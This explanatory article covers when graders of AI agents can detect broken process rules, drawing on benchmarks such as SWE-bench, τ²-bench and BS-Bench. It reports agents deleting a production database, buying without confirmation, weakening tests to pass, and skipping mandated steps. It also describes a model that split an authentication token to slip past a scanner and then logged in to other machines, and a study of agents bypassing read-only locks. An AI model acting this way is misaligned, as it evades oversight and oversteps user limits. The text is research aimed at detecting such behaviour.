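# Which rules given to AI agents can be broken without changing the result a grader checks

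## What does a grader look at when an agent is trained on results?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a shell, a file editor or a booking system. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding and tool use, the scoring program commonly checks only the result. It runs a test suite on the code, or compares the database the agent leaves behind with the one a correct attempt would have produced.

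People who use agents also care about how the work gets done. They tell an agent to leave certain files alone, to ask before it pays for something, or to stop when they say so. Instructions like these, which limit how the agent may work rather than specify what it must produce, are process constraints. An agent can break one and still deliver a result that passes every test. Whether the scoring program detects the violation depends first on what information it receives.

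### A bug fix from instruction to reward

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks built from resolved issues in open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user reported an error when passing "(2*x)/(x-1)" to the function kernS, which used a variable before giving it a value. The agent's instruction is the text of that bug report, and its environment is a copy of SymPy's code from before the repair.

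A language model only produces text, so a separate program, called the harness, lets it act. The harness sends the instruction to the model, carries out any tool call in the reply, returns the output, and repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is finished. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this program the agent harness and distinguishes it from the evaluation harness, which sets the tasks and collects the grades. The word "harness" is often used for both. On the SymPy bug, the model might call a search command to find the file that defines kernS, open the file, and find the branch where the variable never gets a value. It might then edit a few lines, run the failing expression again, and write a closing message that the bug is gone.

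The trajectory is the ordered record of all this, including every message, tool call and tool result. The final state is the environment after the attempt, which here means SymPy's files with a few lines changed. It also includes a final answer if the grader reads one. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may report a booking in its last message, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

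The grader then uses tests that the agent never saw. One group of tests fails on the old code and must pass on the new code. For this bug, it contains the assertion that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The other group passed before the change and must still pass, which guards against damage elsewhere in the library. According to Epoch AI, the evaluation applies the agent's patch to the repository and runs both groups.

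A grader like this is a final-state verifier: its verdict depends only on the final state. Write *s* for the final state and *V* for the grader, and the reward is *R* = *V*(*s*), usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The trajectory does not appear in the formula. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a training step then moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

(*R* − *b*) · Σₜ ∇θ log π(*aₜ* | *hₜ*)

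where *aₜ* is the agent's action at step *t*, *hₜ* is everything in front of the model at that point, π is the probability the model gave to the action, and *b* is a baseline such as the average reward over attempts at the same task. One number multiplies every term in the sum. If the attempt beat the average, the search, the edit and the rerun all become more likely, along with anything else the agent did on the way. Outcome-only training is reinforcement learning in which this reward is the only one.

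Public benchmarks are a reasonable guide to what graders check during training, because the same tools are used to measure agents and to train them. Terminal-Bench (2025), for instance, rebuilt its harness as Harbor partly so developers could use it to generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

### What three well-known graders receive

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent writes verifiers. The agent can go wrong by writing a check that relies on evidence the verifier won't have when it runs, so the paper lists the evidence available to the verifier in each benchmark. Three of the entries cover the benchmarks most relevant here.

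| Benchmark | The agent's job | What the grader receives |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve an issue in a Python project | The patched repository, in which the tests run |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete a technical job at the command line | The filesystem at the end of the attempt |
| τ²-bench | Serve a simulated customer under a company's policy | The messages, the database before, and the database after |

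The entry for SWE-bench Verified matches OpenAI's account of the two groups of tests. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, they increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. That objection is about contamination and doesn't affect the description of the grader.

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task as having four parts: an instruction, a container (an isolated copy of a computer system), a test suite and a reference solution. The tests run on what the agent leaves in the container. The harness also logs the agent's actions, according to Terminal-Bench's documentation, but the log is a separate output. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench downloads the task's artifacts at the end of an attempt, such as a patch,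 a database snapshot or a compiled program, and uploads them to a second container where the verifier runs. A change to a file outside those artifacts would not reach the tests. This separation is a defence against cheating. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench without solving a task, because the official tests ran in a container that the agent or its patch could modify. The separation also allows old attempts to be regraded without running the agents again, which the versioning scheme in Terminal-Bench's version 4.0 announcement calls for when a verifier is repaired.

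Graders for web interfaces can work the same way. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 2,910 small interface tasks with a program that checks the "committed end state". In one task, the agent must filter a table of invoices to show only late payments in euros and click Apply. The program checks that the filters are applied to that table and that two neighbouring tables remain unfiltered, regardless of which menus the agent opened along the way.

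τ²-bench is different: its grader can read more than the final state. The benchmark simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, even define "state" more widely than usual, as the databases plus a log of every action and message, and they define reward as a function of the whole. They list five possible criteria for success:

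- a comparison of the database with the expected one
- assertions about the world at the end, for example that the customer's phone has service
- a check that the agent told the customer the required information
- action matching, which looks in the trajectory for each call in the reference solution
- assertions in ordinary language about the course of the conversation

Each task uses only some of these checks. The telecom tasks use only assertions about the end state, so their grader verifies only the final state. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the airline or banking tasks counts the ordinary-language assertions towards its reward. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which uses τ²-bench for evaluation, reports the database result separately from an "action reward", the share of expected actions that the agent carried out.

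Action matching checks whether the agent made the calls it should have made. By definition, it does not penalize an extra call that the agent should have avoided. Such a call could count against the agent only under another criterion, such as a check for changes to the database.

### Twenty-four tasks on which doing nothing passes

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the τ²-bench grader separates good attempts from bad ones. For each of 146 airline and banking tasks, they mechanically derived variants of the reference solution. One variant did nothing. Some were near-misses, with one step removed or one argument changed to a neighbouring value. Others were harmless variations, such as the reference solution plus an extra call that only reads data. The researchers ran every variant in a fresh environment and recorded the official verdict.

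On 89 tasks the grader judged every attempt correctly. On 33 it rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near-miss; on average, it rejected 53% of the near-misses for each of these tasks. The remaining 24 tasks, all from the airline domain, have reference solutions that never change the database, so an attempt that does nothing passes the database comparison. None of these tasks scores expected calls. On one of them the grader also checks the agent's messages for required information. On the other 23 it checks nothing else, so the empty attempt receives full marks.

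A task is probably like this when the right response is to refuse, or to answer a question without changing any records. The database comparison will still fail an agent that wrongly cancels a reservation. But an agent that looks up the booking, applies the policy and explains the refusal leaves the same database as one that never opens the record, so both get the same reward. Zhang and colleagues constructed their variants with hand-written rules, so the result concerns what the grader can distinguish and is not evidence that trained agents do nothing on these tasks.

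### Why designers grade outcomes

This is deliberate. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, draws on the experience of Terminal-Bench contributors and gives the rule "Grade outcomes, not process." A task may not require the text editor emacs, for example, because vim edits files just as well. Bercovich allows process constraints only to prevent cheating. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has such a constraint. Its agents can use the internet but are told not to look up solutions or hints for the specific task. The Terminal-Bench team calls this instruction "surprisingly effective" but gives no figure.

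The main argument for the rule is that most real problems have several good solutions, and the task writer foresees only some of them. Bercovich describes writing a verifier as a process of discovery: the writer watches agents try different approaches and has to keep accepting the ones that work. A test that requires a particular library the task never asked for will needlessly fail good solutions that don't use it.

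Checks that follow one solution too closely are also brittle. When 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI, they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. That figure is probably too high, since OpenAI used the most severe of three annotators' ratings, but the individual cases are still serious. In one, the bug report describes a scikit-learn function that ignores one of its arguments, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that scikit-learn's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not see. A test of method can go wrong in even more ways than these tests of results, because it has to anticipate every legitimate sequence of steps.

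Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in machine-written verifiers. Their system uses nine principles for writing verifiers, which include judging the outcomes a task requires and ignoring implementation details the task leaves open. When they removed the principles, agreement with the official τ²-bench verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The verifiers also made more assertions and rejected more correct attempts. Because they removed all nine principles together, the drop does not measure the effect of the outcome rule alone.

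The final state is also harder to fake than the conversation. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, and a grader can only tell by checking the database. Zhang and colleagues therefore instruct their system to judge a requirement by the state whenever both the state and the conversation are relevant to it.

### Methods that the user has forbidden

All of these are good arguments when the user doesn't care which method the agent uses, such as which editor it uses to change a file, but they don't cover methods the user has ruled out. A user who writes "do not touch the production database" has limited which methods are acceptable, so a grader that accepts any method that gets the right result is grading a different request from the one the user made.

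Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe how an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, and how OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They argue that average success rates conceal such behaviour. Some obligations do not appear in the task itself. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the company's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a refund and a report afterwards.

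The objection that graders are brittle when they check an agent's steps applies only partly to checking for broken rules. An author who tests whether an agent solved a problem in the right way has to know all the right ways, but testing for a forbidden command requires knowing only that command. In Anthropic's own example of a brittle grader, its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a τ²-bench booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, and Anthropic counts the result as a better solution for the user. It may be, but the airline, which wrote the policy, might disagree, and the final booking doesn't show whether the airline would have allowed the steps that led to it.

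A defender of outcome grading can reply that the author should write the prohibition into the outcome: if certain files must stay as they are, compare them at the end. That works as long as breaking the rule leaves some difference in the final state for the grader to find. The rules that users give to agents fall into five kinds, and the answer need not be the same for each:

- Forbidden tools. A developer asks for the SymPy bug fix and adds that the agent must not search the web.
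- Limits on files. The agent may edit the module that contains the bug and nothing else in the repository.
- Required permissions and checks. A shopping agent must get the user's confirmation before it places an order.
- Budget caps. The agent may make at most twenty tool calls.
- Requests to stop. Halfway through a long clean-up of a mailbox, the user writes that the agent should stop at once.

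## When can a grader tell that a rule was broken?

An agent could work out the SymPy bug fix by reading the code, or it could break the ban on web searches and copy SymPy's own fix. If the resulting files are identical, any program that inspects only those files must give both attempts the same verdict.

The same reasoning covers every rule and every grader. Let *T* be the trajectory of an attempt and *e*(*T*) the evidence about it that the grader receives. For a final-state verifier, *e*(*T*) is the final state *s*. For a grader that reads the whole log, it is *T* itself. The verdict is then *V*(*e*(*T*)), where *V* can be a test suite, a language model or a human reviewer. A grader can decide a rule without error if, and only if, no compliant trajectory produces the same evidence as a violating one. The proof takes two lines:

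1. If a compliant *T₁* and a violating *T₂* give *e*(*T₁*) = *e*(*T₂*), then *V*(*e*(*T₁*)) = *V*(*e*(*T₂*)), and this single verdict is wrong for one of them.
2. If no such pair exists, let *V* report a violation whenever some violating trajectory produces the evidence at hand. *V* is then right about every trajectory.

*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) uses the same kind of pair to prove a theorem about systems that enforce rules on agents. Under the theorem's assumptions, no function of a yes-or-no enforcement signal can determine whether a trajectory belongs to a given set of behaviours. The same is true of a signal with more possible values, unless it encodes how far the trajectory is from that set.

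The limit comes from the information the grader has, so a more capable grader doesn't remove it. The second line of the proof shows only that a correct *V* exists, and somebody still has to write it.

### One instruction, several outcomes

A trace is a difference that a violation causes in the final state. Violations fall into four classes:

- A checked violation leaves a trace that the grader reads and penalises.
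- An unchecked violation leaves a trace that the grader does not read.
- After a traceless violation, the final state is the same as one a compliant attempt could have left.
- A rewarded violation changes the inspected state in a way that the grader scores as success.

A violation is traceless if an agent that followed the rule could have produced the same result, even if it probably wouldn't have. Without the web, the agent that copied SymPy's repair would probably have written a somewhat different fix, so its search did affect the files. But a compliant agent could have written the same lines, so the files don't prove that the agent searched.

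The wording of a rule doesn't determine whether a grader can tell that it was broken. For example, if an agent is told to edit only the module that contains the bug but also changes a second file, the instruction alone doesn't show whether the grader can detect the extra change.

| What the agent does to the second file | What the environment keeps and the grader reads | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a debugging line in it | The grader compares every other file with the original | Checked |
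| Leaves a debugging line in it | The grader runs tests that the line does not affect | Unchecked |
| Adds the line, then removes it | The environment keeps only the final files | Traceless |
| Adds the line, then removes it | The environment keeps every saved version, and the grader compares them all | Checked |
| Changes test settings so that every test reports a pass | The grader runs the tests with those settings | Rewarded |
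| Changes test settings so that every test reports a pass | The grader restores the settings before it runs the tests | Unchecked |

In the last row, the agent no longer gains from the edit, but it isn't penalized for it either. If it also fixed the bug, it gets full marks despite having broken the rule, so protecting the tests from tampering doesn't enforce the instruction.

### Requirements that nobody tested

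A violation that no test checks for is the easiest to deal with, because the evidence is already in the final state. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a grader can miss when a test is missing. It contains 303 repair tasks in 75 open-source Python repositories, built around requirements that maintainers had raised when reviewing proposed changes. In one task, the faulty code exports a table to the file format of Stata, a statistics program, and silently accepts data types that it doesn't support. The repair should make the code raise an error, and the additional requirement is that the error message must name the unsupported type.

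Each task has a functional test for the bug and a separate constraint test for the requirement. He and colleagues kept a task only if the tests gave these results:

| Version of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Pass | Not part of the check |
| With the bug inserted | Fail | Not part of the check |
| Repair that ignores the requirement | Pass | Fail |
| Repair that meets the requirement | Pass | Pass |

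The third version shows that a patch can fix the bug without meeting the requirement, and the fourth shows that a patch can do both. Four language models then attempted every task, with the requirement included in their instructions. Of the 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 (34.3%) failed the constraint tests. The failure rate was lowest for GPT-5.5, at 29.5%, and highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 53.6%, though GPT-4o-mini had only 28 functional passes.

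A grader with only the functional tests would have accepted all 221 patches. It would have had the same patches that the constraint tests checked, but no test for the constraints.

The researchers selected tasks in which a natural repair can fix the bug and still break the requirement, so the 34.3% is not an estimate for ordinary software work. A failed constraint test also does not show that the agent ignored the instruction, because the agent may have tried to follow it and made a mistake. The instruction did have an effect, since the number of patches that passed both tests fell from 423 to 360 when He and colleagues left it out.

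Following the requirement may also have made bugs harder to fix. GPT-5.4-mini fixed the bug in 71.6% of tasks without the requirement and 61.7% with it, so a grader that ran only the functional tests would have scored the model higher when it wasn't told the rule. Each model attempted each task once per condition, and He et al. caution against reading the difference as a general causal effect.

The same gap can affect the main request. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of coding tasks, lists tests with such low coverage that incomplete fixes can pass. More tests would help there too. But SWE-Gate's requirements concern what a patch contains, and it excludes review comments about workflow, so its results provide little evidence about rules on how an agent must work.

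### Which actions change the stored state

Adding another test to a grader helps only if the violation left something the test can check. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reads, which retrieve information, writes, which change the environment, and communications, which send messages to the user. In its model, only writes change the environment's stored state. Reads add to what the agent has observed, and communications add to the conversation.

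A grader that checks only the stored state can't enforce a ban on a read. Removing a forbidden lookup from a trajectory while keeping all the writes produces a compliant trajectory with the same final state, provided that an agent could have made those writes without the information. The same argument applies to a forbidden message, and to a required lookup or message that the agent left out.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it sorts grading criteria by the evidence they need. One category covers actions that leave "no final-state residue", such as sending a message or notification, or looking something up. Only the trajectory shows whether these actions happened.

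Some violations of rules about writes also don't show in the final result. An agent can undo a forbidden edit, as in the table above. It can make two permitted changes in the wrong order and end up with the same database. It can type a number into a report instead of calculating it from the source data, and if the number is correct, the report looks the same. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* has separate categories for the order of events and for how the agent produced a value.

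*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the boundaries of an assignment, counts a tool call that crosses the boundary as a violation even if the call, such as a write, returns an error and changes nothing. Considering the call without making it does not count.

Real computer systems often keep more records than this model assumes. A web server may log each request, a file system may store the time someone last opened a file, and a mail program usually keeps a copy of what it sends. These records mean that a read or a message can leave a trace. The division into reads, writes and communications is therefore a good default, but one has to check the actual environment before relying on it.

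The stored state can also contain evidence that is missing from the log. In a case from *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), an agent sends a requested slide deck to a requested group. The log looks like a record of a routine internal email, and a language model that judges it finds no harm. But the group's membership list, which the agent never displayed, includes an address outside the organisation. The log would be the same if every member were an employee, so a grader can't detect the harm from the log alone but can detect it by checking the membership list.

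### Evidence that only shifts the odds

Under the evidence test, a single compliant trajectory that matches a violating one rules out an error-free grader, even if such a match would almost never occur. For example, an agent might break a rule by copying a 200-line patch from the web, including the original programmer's jokes and spelling mistakes. This violation is traceless by definition because a compliant agent could in theory have written the same text, but in practice the files are strong evidence of copying.

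To measure evidence of this kind, let *P* be the probability distribution of the evidence when the agent complies, and *Q* the distribution when it violates the rule. Suppose half of all attempts are violations. A grader reports a violation whenever the evidence falls in some set *A*. Its accuracy is

½ · *Q*(*A*) + ½ · (1 − *P*(*A*)) = ½ + ½ · (*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)).

The largest value of *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) over all *A* is the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. The best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2. The grader reaches it by reporting a violation whenever the evidence is more probable under violation than under compliance. TV ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical and the grader can do no better than a coin toss, to 1, when the two kinds of attempt never produce the same evidence and the grader can always be right.

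Suppose that 90% of the attempts that used the web contain a comment worded like the one in SymPy's official repair, and that 30% of compliant attempts contain it too, perhaps because the repair was in the model's training data. If the comment is the only evidence, TV is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and no grader can exceed 80% accuracy. The best grader reports a violation whenever it finds the comment. It correctly classifies 90% of the violating attempts and 70% of the compliant ones.

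More evidence can raise the limit. Suppose a second mark has the same frequencies as the first and occurs independently of it within each group of attempts. The two marks then appear together in 81% of violating attempts and 9% of compliant ones. A grader that reports a violation only when it finds both marks is right in 86% of cases, the highest accuracy possible with these two marks.

If only 5% of attempts break the rule, a grader that relies on the single comment is right 71% of the time, and only about 14% of the attempts it flags are real violations. A program that approves every attempt would be right 95% of the time but would find no violations.

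A mark that never appears in compliant work is more useful here, even if more violations lack it. If it appears in 60% of violating attempts and no compliant ones, TV is again 0.6, and the accuracy limit with equal numbers of violating and compliant attempts is again 80%. But the grader never classifies a compliant attempt as a violation, and when 5% of attempts are violations, its accuracy is 98%. *ScopeBench* uses this kind of one-sided evidence. If an agent submits a particular flag, a program counts the violation as proven. Otherwise, a language model searches the trajectory for other violations, because the absence of the flag doesn't show that the agent complied.

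All these limits depend on the agent, because *P* and *Q* describe its behaviour. If an agent learns to leave out the telltale comment, the same grader becomes less accurate.

### Is a broken promise undetectable from text?

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) describes an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open each of fifty files individually. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty with a single batched call. Shin claims that no human or language-model observer, "present or future", can detect this from the assistant's text alone.

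The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let *B* be 1 if the assistant followed the instruction and 0 if it didn't. Let *Y* be its text and *f*(*Y*) whatever an observer concludes from the text. Then

*I*(*B*; *f*(*Y*)) ≤ *I*(*B*; *Y*).

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero only if they are independent. The inequality means that an observer can't extract more information from the text than the text contains. It doesn't limit how much the text contains, so it would hold even if the text revealed the method completely.

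Shin gets to zero by considering what remains of *B* after the best prediction from the text. This residual is *D* = *B* − E[*B* | *Y*], where E[*B* | *Y*] is the average of *B* given the text, and the theorem is that *I*(*D*; *f*(*Y*)) = 0. By construction, *D* averages zero for every text, but this does not guarantee that it is independent of the text, so Shin assumes independence (A4 in the appendix). Shin argues that this assumption holds for the experimental sessions because the pattern of shortcuts did not vary with what the assistant had promised.

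For a rule that an assistant either follows or breaks, this assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the assistant complied, given the text *y*. Then *D* equals 1 − *p*(*y*) with probability *p*(*y*), and −*p*(*y*) otherwise. When *p*(*y*) is strictly between 0 and 1, changing it changes the possible values of *D*, so *D* can have the same distribution for every text only if *p*(*y*) is the same for every text. In that case, a grader can't learn anything about compliance from the text. The alternative is that *p*(*y*) is always 0 or 1, so a grader could determine from the text whether the assistant complied. Shin excludes that case by requiring behaviour to vary among sessions with the same text.

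The appendix also mentions a weaker condition, that the residual averages zero and has the same variance for every text. Violations can still be detectable under this condition. Suppose the assistant complied with probability 0.9 for half of the texts and 0.1 for the other half. The variance is 0.09 in both halves, but an observer who knows these probabilities can guess with 90% accuracy whether it complied.

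Shin points out that an assistant can write "I will read each file individually" and then either read the files one by one or make a batched call. A reader who has only that sentence can't always tell which happened. How often readers can tell from the complete text has to be measured, and Shin's trial with text-only judges, on 29 items, is too small to show that they never can.

The person who sets the task can also make the text more informative by planting errors in the files, as Shin does to check whether the assistant did the work. If the batched tool missed those errors, an assistant that reported them would give the reader some evidence that it opened the files itself.

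### Storing the past in the final state

A rule about what happens during an attempt can also become a rule about its final state if the environment records those events. Computer scientists have long used this technique to prove that programs meet their specifications. Abadi and Lamport's *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1988) describes a history variable as an addition to the state that "merely records past actions", and credits the idea to earlier work.

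*Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) gives the example of a device that displays 0 and 1 in turn and stores nothing else. The usual proof that it implements a specification with a full clock requires calculating the clock's value from the device's current state. That is impossible because the display shows the same digit at every second tick. A history variable that counts the ticks supplies the missing value. The paper explains that adding such a variable leaves the system's set of possible behaviours unchanged.

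A harness can replace the state *s* with the pair (*s*, *r*), where *r* is a record that starts empty and to which the harness adds each action the agent takes. This turns a statement about the whole attempt, "the agent never used the search tool", into one about the final state, "*r* contains no search call", which a short program can check. Many rules need a much smaller record. A counter is enough for a limit on tool calls. If the customer must confirm before the agent orders, a single yes-or-no value can record whether the agent ever ordered before the customer confirmed.

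*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. If the agent makes three $90 purchases in a day, a check that receives only one purchase at a time approves all three, although they total $270. No improvement to that check will help unless it also receives the earlier amounts. If the state includes a running total, the violation is obvious after the third purchase.

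Another of their examples shows that the record should contain the original events. Under an insurer's policy, any application with three or more material exceptions must go to a more senior decision-maker. One application starts with four. Later steps correct an address, merge a duplicate claim and classify a discrepancy as immaterial, which leaves one, so the application passes the final check. Each step was authorized, but together they settled a matter that the senior decision-maker should have decided. A check can detect this from the original exceptions, but not from the latest count alone.

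Some violations leave no evidence unless the agent's actions are recorded. Even then, a violation affects the result only if the grader reads the record and penalises the violation. In τ²-bench, for instance, a forbidden lookup appears in the log but affects the reward only if one of the task's criteria covers it.

The record also has to be accurate, which is easier to guarantee in a mathematical proof than on a computer that an agent controls. A command line usually saves its history in an ordinary file, which an agent with write access can edit, so the harness should keep the record somewhere the agent can't change it. Even then, a log of tool calls may not be detailed enough. If the agent runs a script that searches the web, the log may show only the command that started the script. Enforcing the ban on web searches would also require a record of network traffic.

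## Do broken limits on tools and files show in the result?

When an agent breaks a rule about which tools it may run or which files it may open or change, a grader that inspects the final state can find the violation only if the forbidden action left a change that is still there at the end of the attempt. For example, installing banned software adds files to the disk, but a forbidden file search normally leaves the disk as it was.

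### Four rules about tools

The table covers four rules that a developer might add to a coding task. In each example, the agent works in a container that keeps files but no record of commands, and the grader runs a test suite on the finished code.

| Rule | Violation | Trace | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not search with `grep` | The agent runs `grep` and reads the matches | None | Traceless |
| Do not use NumPy | The finished code calls NumPy to do the required work, and the grader's machine has NumPy | The import and the calls in the code | Rewarded |
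| Do not use NumPy | The agent uses it in a throwaway script, then deletes the script and the package | None | Traceless |
| Make no network requests | The agent downloads a page | None in the container, though the remote server may log the request | Traceless, or unchecked if the server keeps a log |
| Make no network requests | The agent uploads a file to a public site | The file on that site | Unchecked |
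| Open each file separately | The agent reads fifty files with one batched call | None | Traceless |

The `grep` command prints every line that matches a pattern. A developer might ban it because searching a large shared drive slows it down for everyone else. The matches go into the agent's conversation, and the slowdown is over before the grader starts.

The ban on NumPy, a package for numerical work, can produce all four classes. If the grader's machine lacks NumPy, the import fails and the tests reject the code. The violation is then checked, but only by luck, and the error looks like an ordinary bug. Terminal-Bench's separate verifier container can have this effect, because a package that the agent installs in its own container doesn't reach the verifier unless the task lists it among the artifacts. If the grader's machine has NumPy and the code imports it but never uses it, the tests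 pass with or without the import, so the violation is unchecked. Whoever writes the grader can catch every import left in the finished code with a short program that scans for it, but no such scan will find the throwaway script.

A network request that uploads data leaves more evidence than one that downloads it, which adds at most a line to a log on somebody else's machine. An upload changes what that machine stores. Anyone with access could check this, but a test suite running in a container doesn't.

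The last rule requires a method instead of forbidding one. An agent can read fifty files one by one or all at once without changing them, so if it writes the same summary either way, the results are identical.

### Reading fifty files one at a time

Shin used a benchmark called BS-Bench, which scores compliance from the log of tool calls, to measure how often models follow a rule like this. In the main experiment, six models from 2024 and 2025 had to check a set of fifty files. They could open the files one by one or use a tool that processed them as a batch. Shin ran ten sessions for each model under each of four framings, 240 in total. The table gives the compliance rates as percentages.

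| Model | "Check these files" | "Do NOT batch read" | "As a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 60 | 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 62 | 48 |

Shin's headline result, in the first column, is that no model complied in any of the 60 sessions with the default framing. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and bypassed it each time. But the wording Shin gives for this framing, "check these files", doesn't rule out a batched call. The second column is a better test of whether a model obeys a ban, and there four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time. GPT-4o never did, although it often complied when the prompt addressed it as an auditor. With only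 ten sessions in each cell, that oddity is weak evidence. The results show that an explicit ban can work very well for some models and hardly at all for others.

A second experiment, with 120 sessions, removed the tools that made delegation possible. Average compliance rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini went from 0% to 100%, while Llama 3.3 70B reached only 24%. The models could therefore usually do the work file by file, but this is little evidence of obedience, because they no longer had a batch tool to misuse. In another 30 sessions with the default framing, a single message correcting the agent produced compliance every time. Shin also varied whether the batch tool reported its findings honestly or deceptively. This made no detectable difference to how often the models used it, so they don't seem to have chosen it for its reliability.

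Agents can break rules even when they have no shortcut. Shin tested a privacy task with no batch tool, in which the agent had to scan for personal information, mask it, and only then analyse the data. Average compliance was 4%, compared with 97% on a task that required the agent to record a reason for each decision. Shin's explanation is that training rewards detailed, helpful answers but not the order of steps. The user also receives the recorded reasons, but may not be able to tell from the analysis whether the masking came first. The contrast fits the idea that models neglect rules whose violations don't show in the result, but doesn't establish it, because the tasks differ in other ways and Shin compared finished models without varying the reward used to train them.

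BS-Bench has a single author, and all of its models are old by current standards, so its rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for current agents. The design is still useful because it takes these numbers from the log, and they couldn't have been obtained from the fifty files.

### Why writes leave traces and reads usually don't

For limits on files, the corresponding table looks like this.

| Rule | Violation | Trace | Class |
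|---|---|---|---|
| Read only the faulty module | The agent opens a file of passwords | None | Traceless |
| Change only the faulty module | The agent also tidies up a second module, and the tests still pass | The changed module | Unchecked, or checked if the grader compares files |
| Change only the faulty module | The agent edits a second module to try out an idea, then restores it | None in the files' contents | Traceless |
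| Do not edit the tests | The agent weakens a test, and the grader runs the weakened version | The weakened test | Rewarded |
| Do not edit the tests | The agent weakens a test, and the grader replaces it before running the suite | The edit in the agent's version | Unchecked |
| Do not edit the settings file | The agent puts the requested feature there, and it works | The changed settings | Rewarded |

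Cao and colleagues divide actions into writes, which change the stored state, and reads, which add only to what the agent has seen. A write stays on the disk until something overwrites it, but a forbidden read can affect the evidence only through a later write. For example, if the agent opens the password file and copies a password into its code, the copied password is a trace. The read leaves no trace if the agent only uses what it learned to choose between two edits that a compliant agent might also have made.

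OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a serious attempt at a forbidden read by a model used internally and trained to work on its own for very long periods. On one problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so the scanner never received the whole string. If an agent submits a solution obtained this way, a grader that only runs the submission has no basis for rejecting it.

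The same account includes a milder case, from when OpenAI replayed old tasks with new safeguards. The model found that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to the same user's other machines. It also tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. OpenAI judged this low in severity and says the model had no good reason to do it. Looking around on another machine doesn't change the code the agent hands over.

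### How the trace of a write can disappear

Limits on writing to files are easier to check, but a grader can still miss a violation if it receives too little of the environment. Many coding graders receive a patch, which lists the differences between the original files and the final ones. If an agent edits an off-limits module and later restores it, the patch doesn't show the edit. The full repository shows it only if the agent committed the edit before restoring the module, because Git, the version control program most software projects use, records only committed versions.

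A forbidden write can also fall outside what the grader receives. An agent allowed to change only one module might also edit a configuration file in the user's home directory, and a patch to the project wouldn't include that edit.

Protecting a grader from an agent's edits to test files can also hide those edits. SWE-bench's grader uses tests that the agent never saw, so it has to add them after the attempt. When a grader adds tests by overwriting whole files, any changes the agent made to those files disappear before the tests run. An instruction not to edit the tests is therefore checked only if the grader compares the agent's files with the originals before overwriting them.

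A project's own tools may reformat or regenerate a file automatically, and a strict comparison of the file before and after the agent's work would then count a compliant agent as a violator. For a file that nobody has any reason to change, comparing checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) takes little computation and is almost never wrong. The rule "change only what is necessary" can't be checked this way, because someone has to judge what was necessary.

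### Files that an agent has to unlock first

Sometimes a technical lock, such as a read-only permission, protects a file. To edit the file, an agent has to commit two violations, removing the lock and making the edit, and each leaves a different trace.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested what coding agents do when they encounter such a lock. They took 100 recorded sessions between developers and Claude Code, cut each partway through, and let a different model continue as the agent. A second model, the auditor, wrote the user's messages and the results of tool calls. It steered the session towards a feature that required changing one file. When the agent tried to write to that file, the auditor returned a read-only error. A judge decided whether the agent had tried to make the protected content writable or to write it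 by another route.

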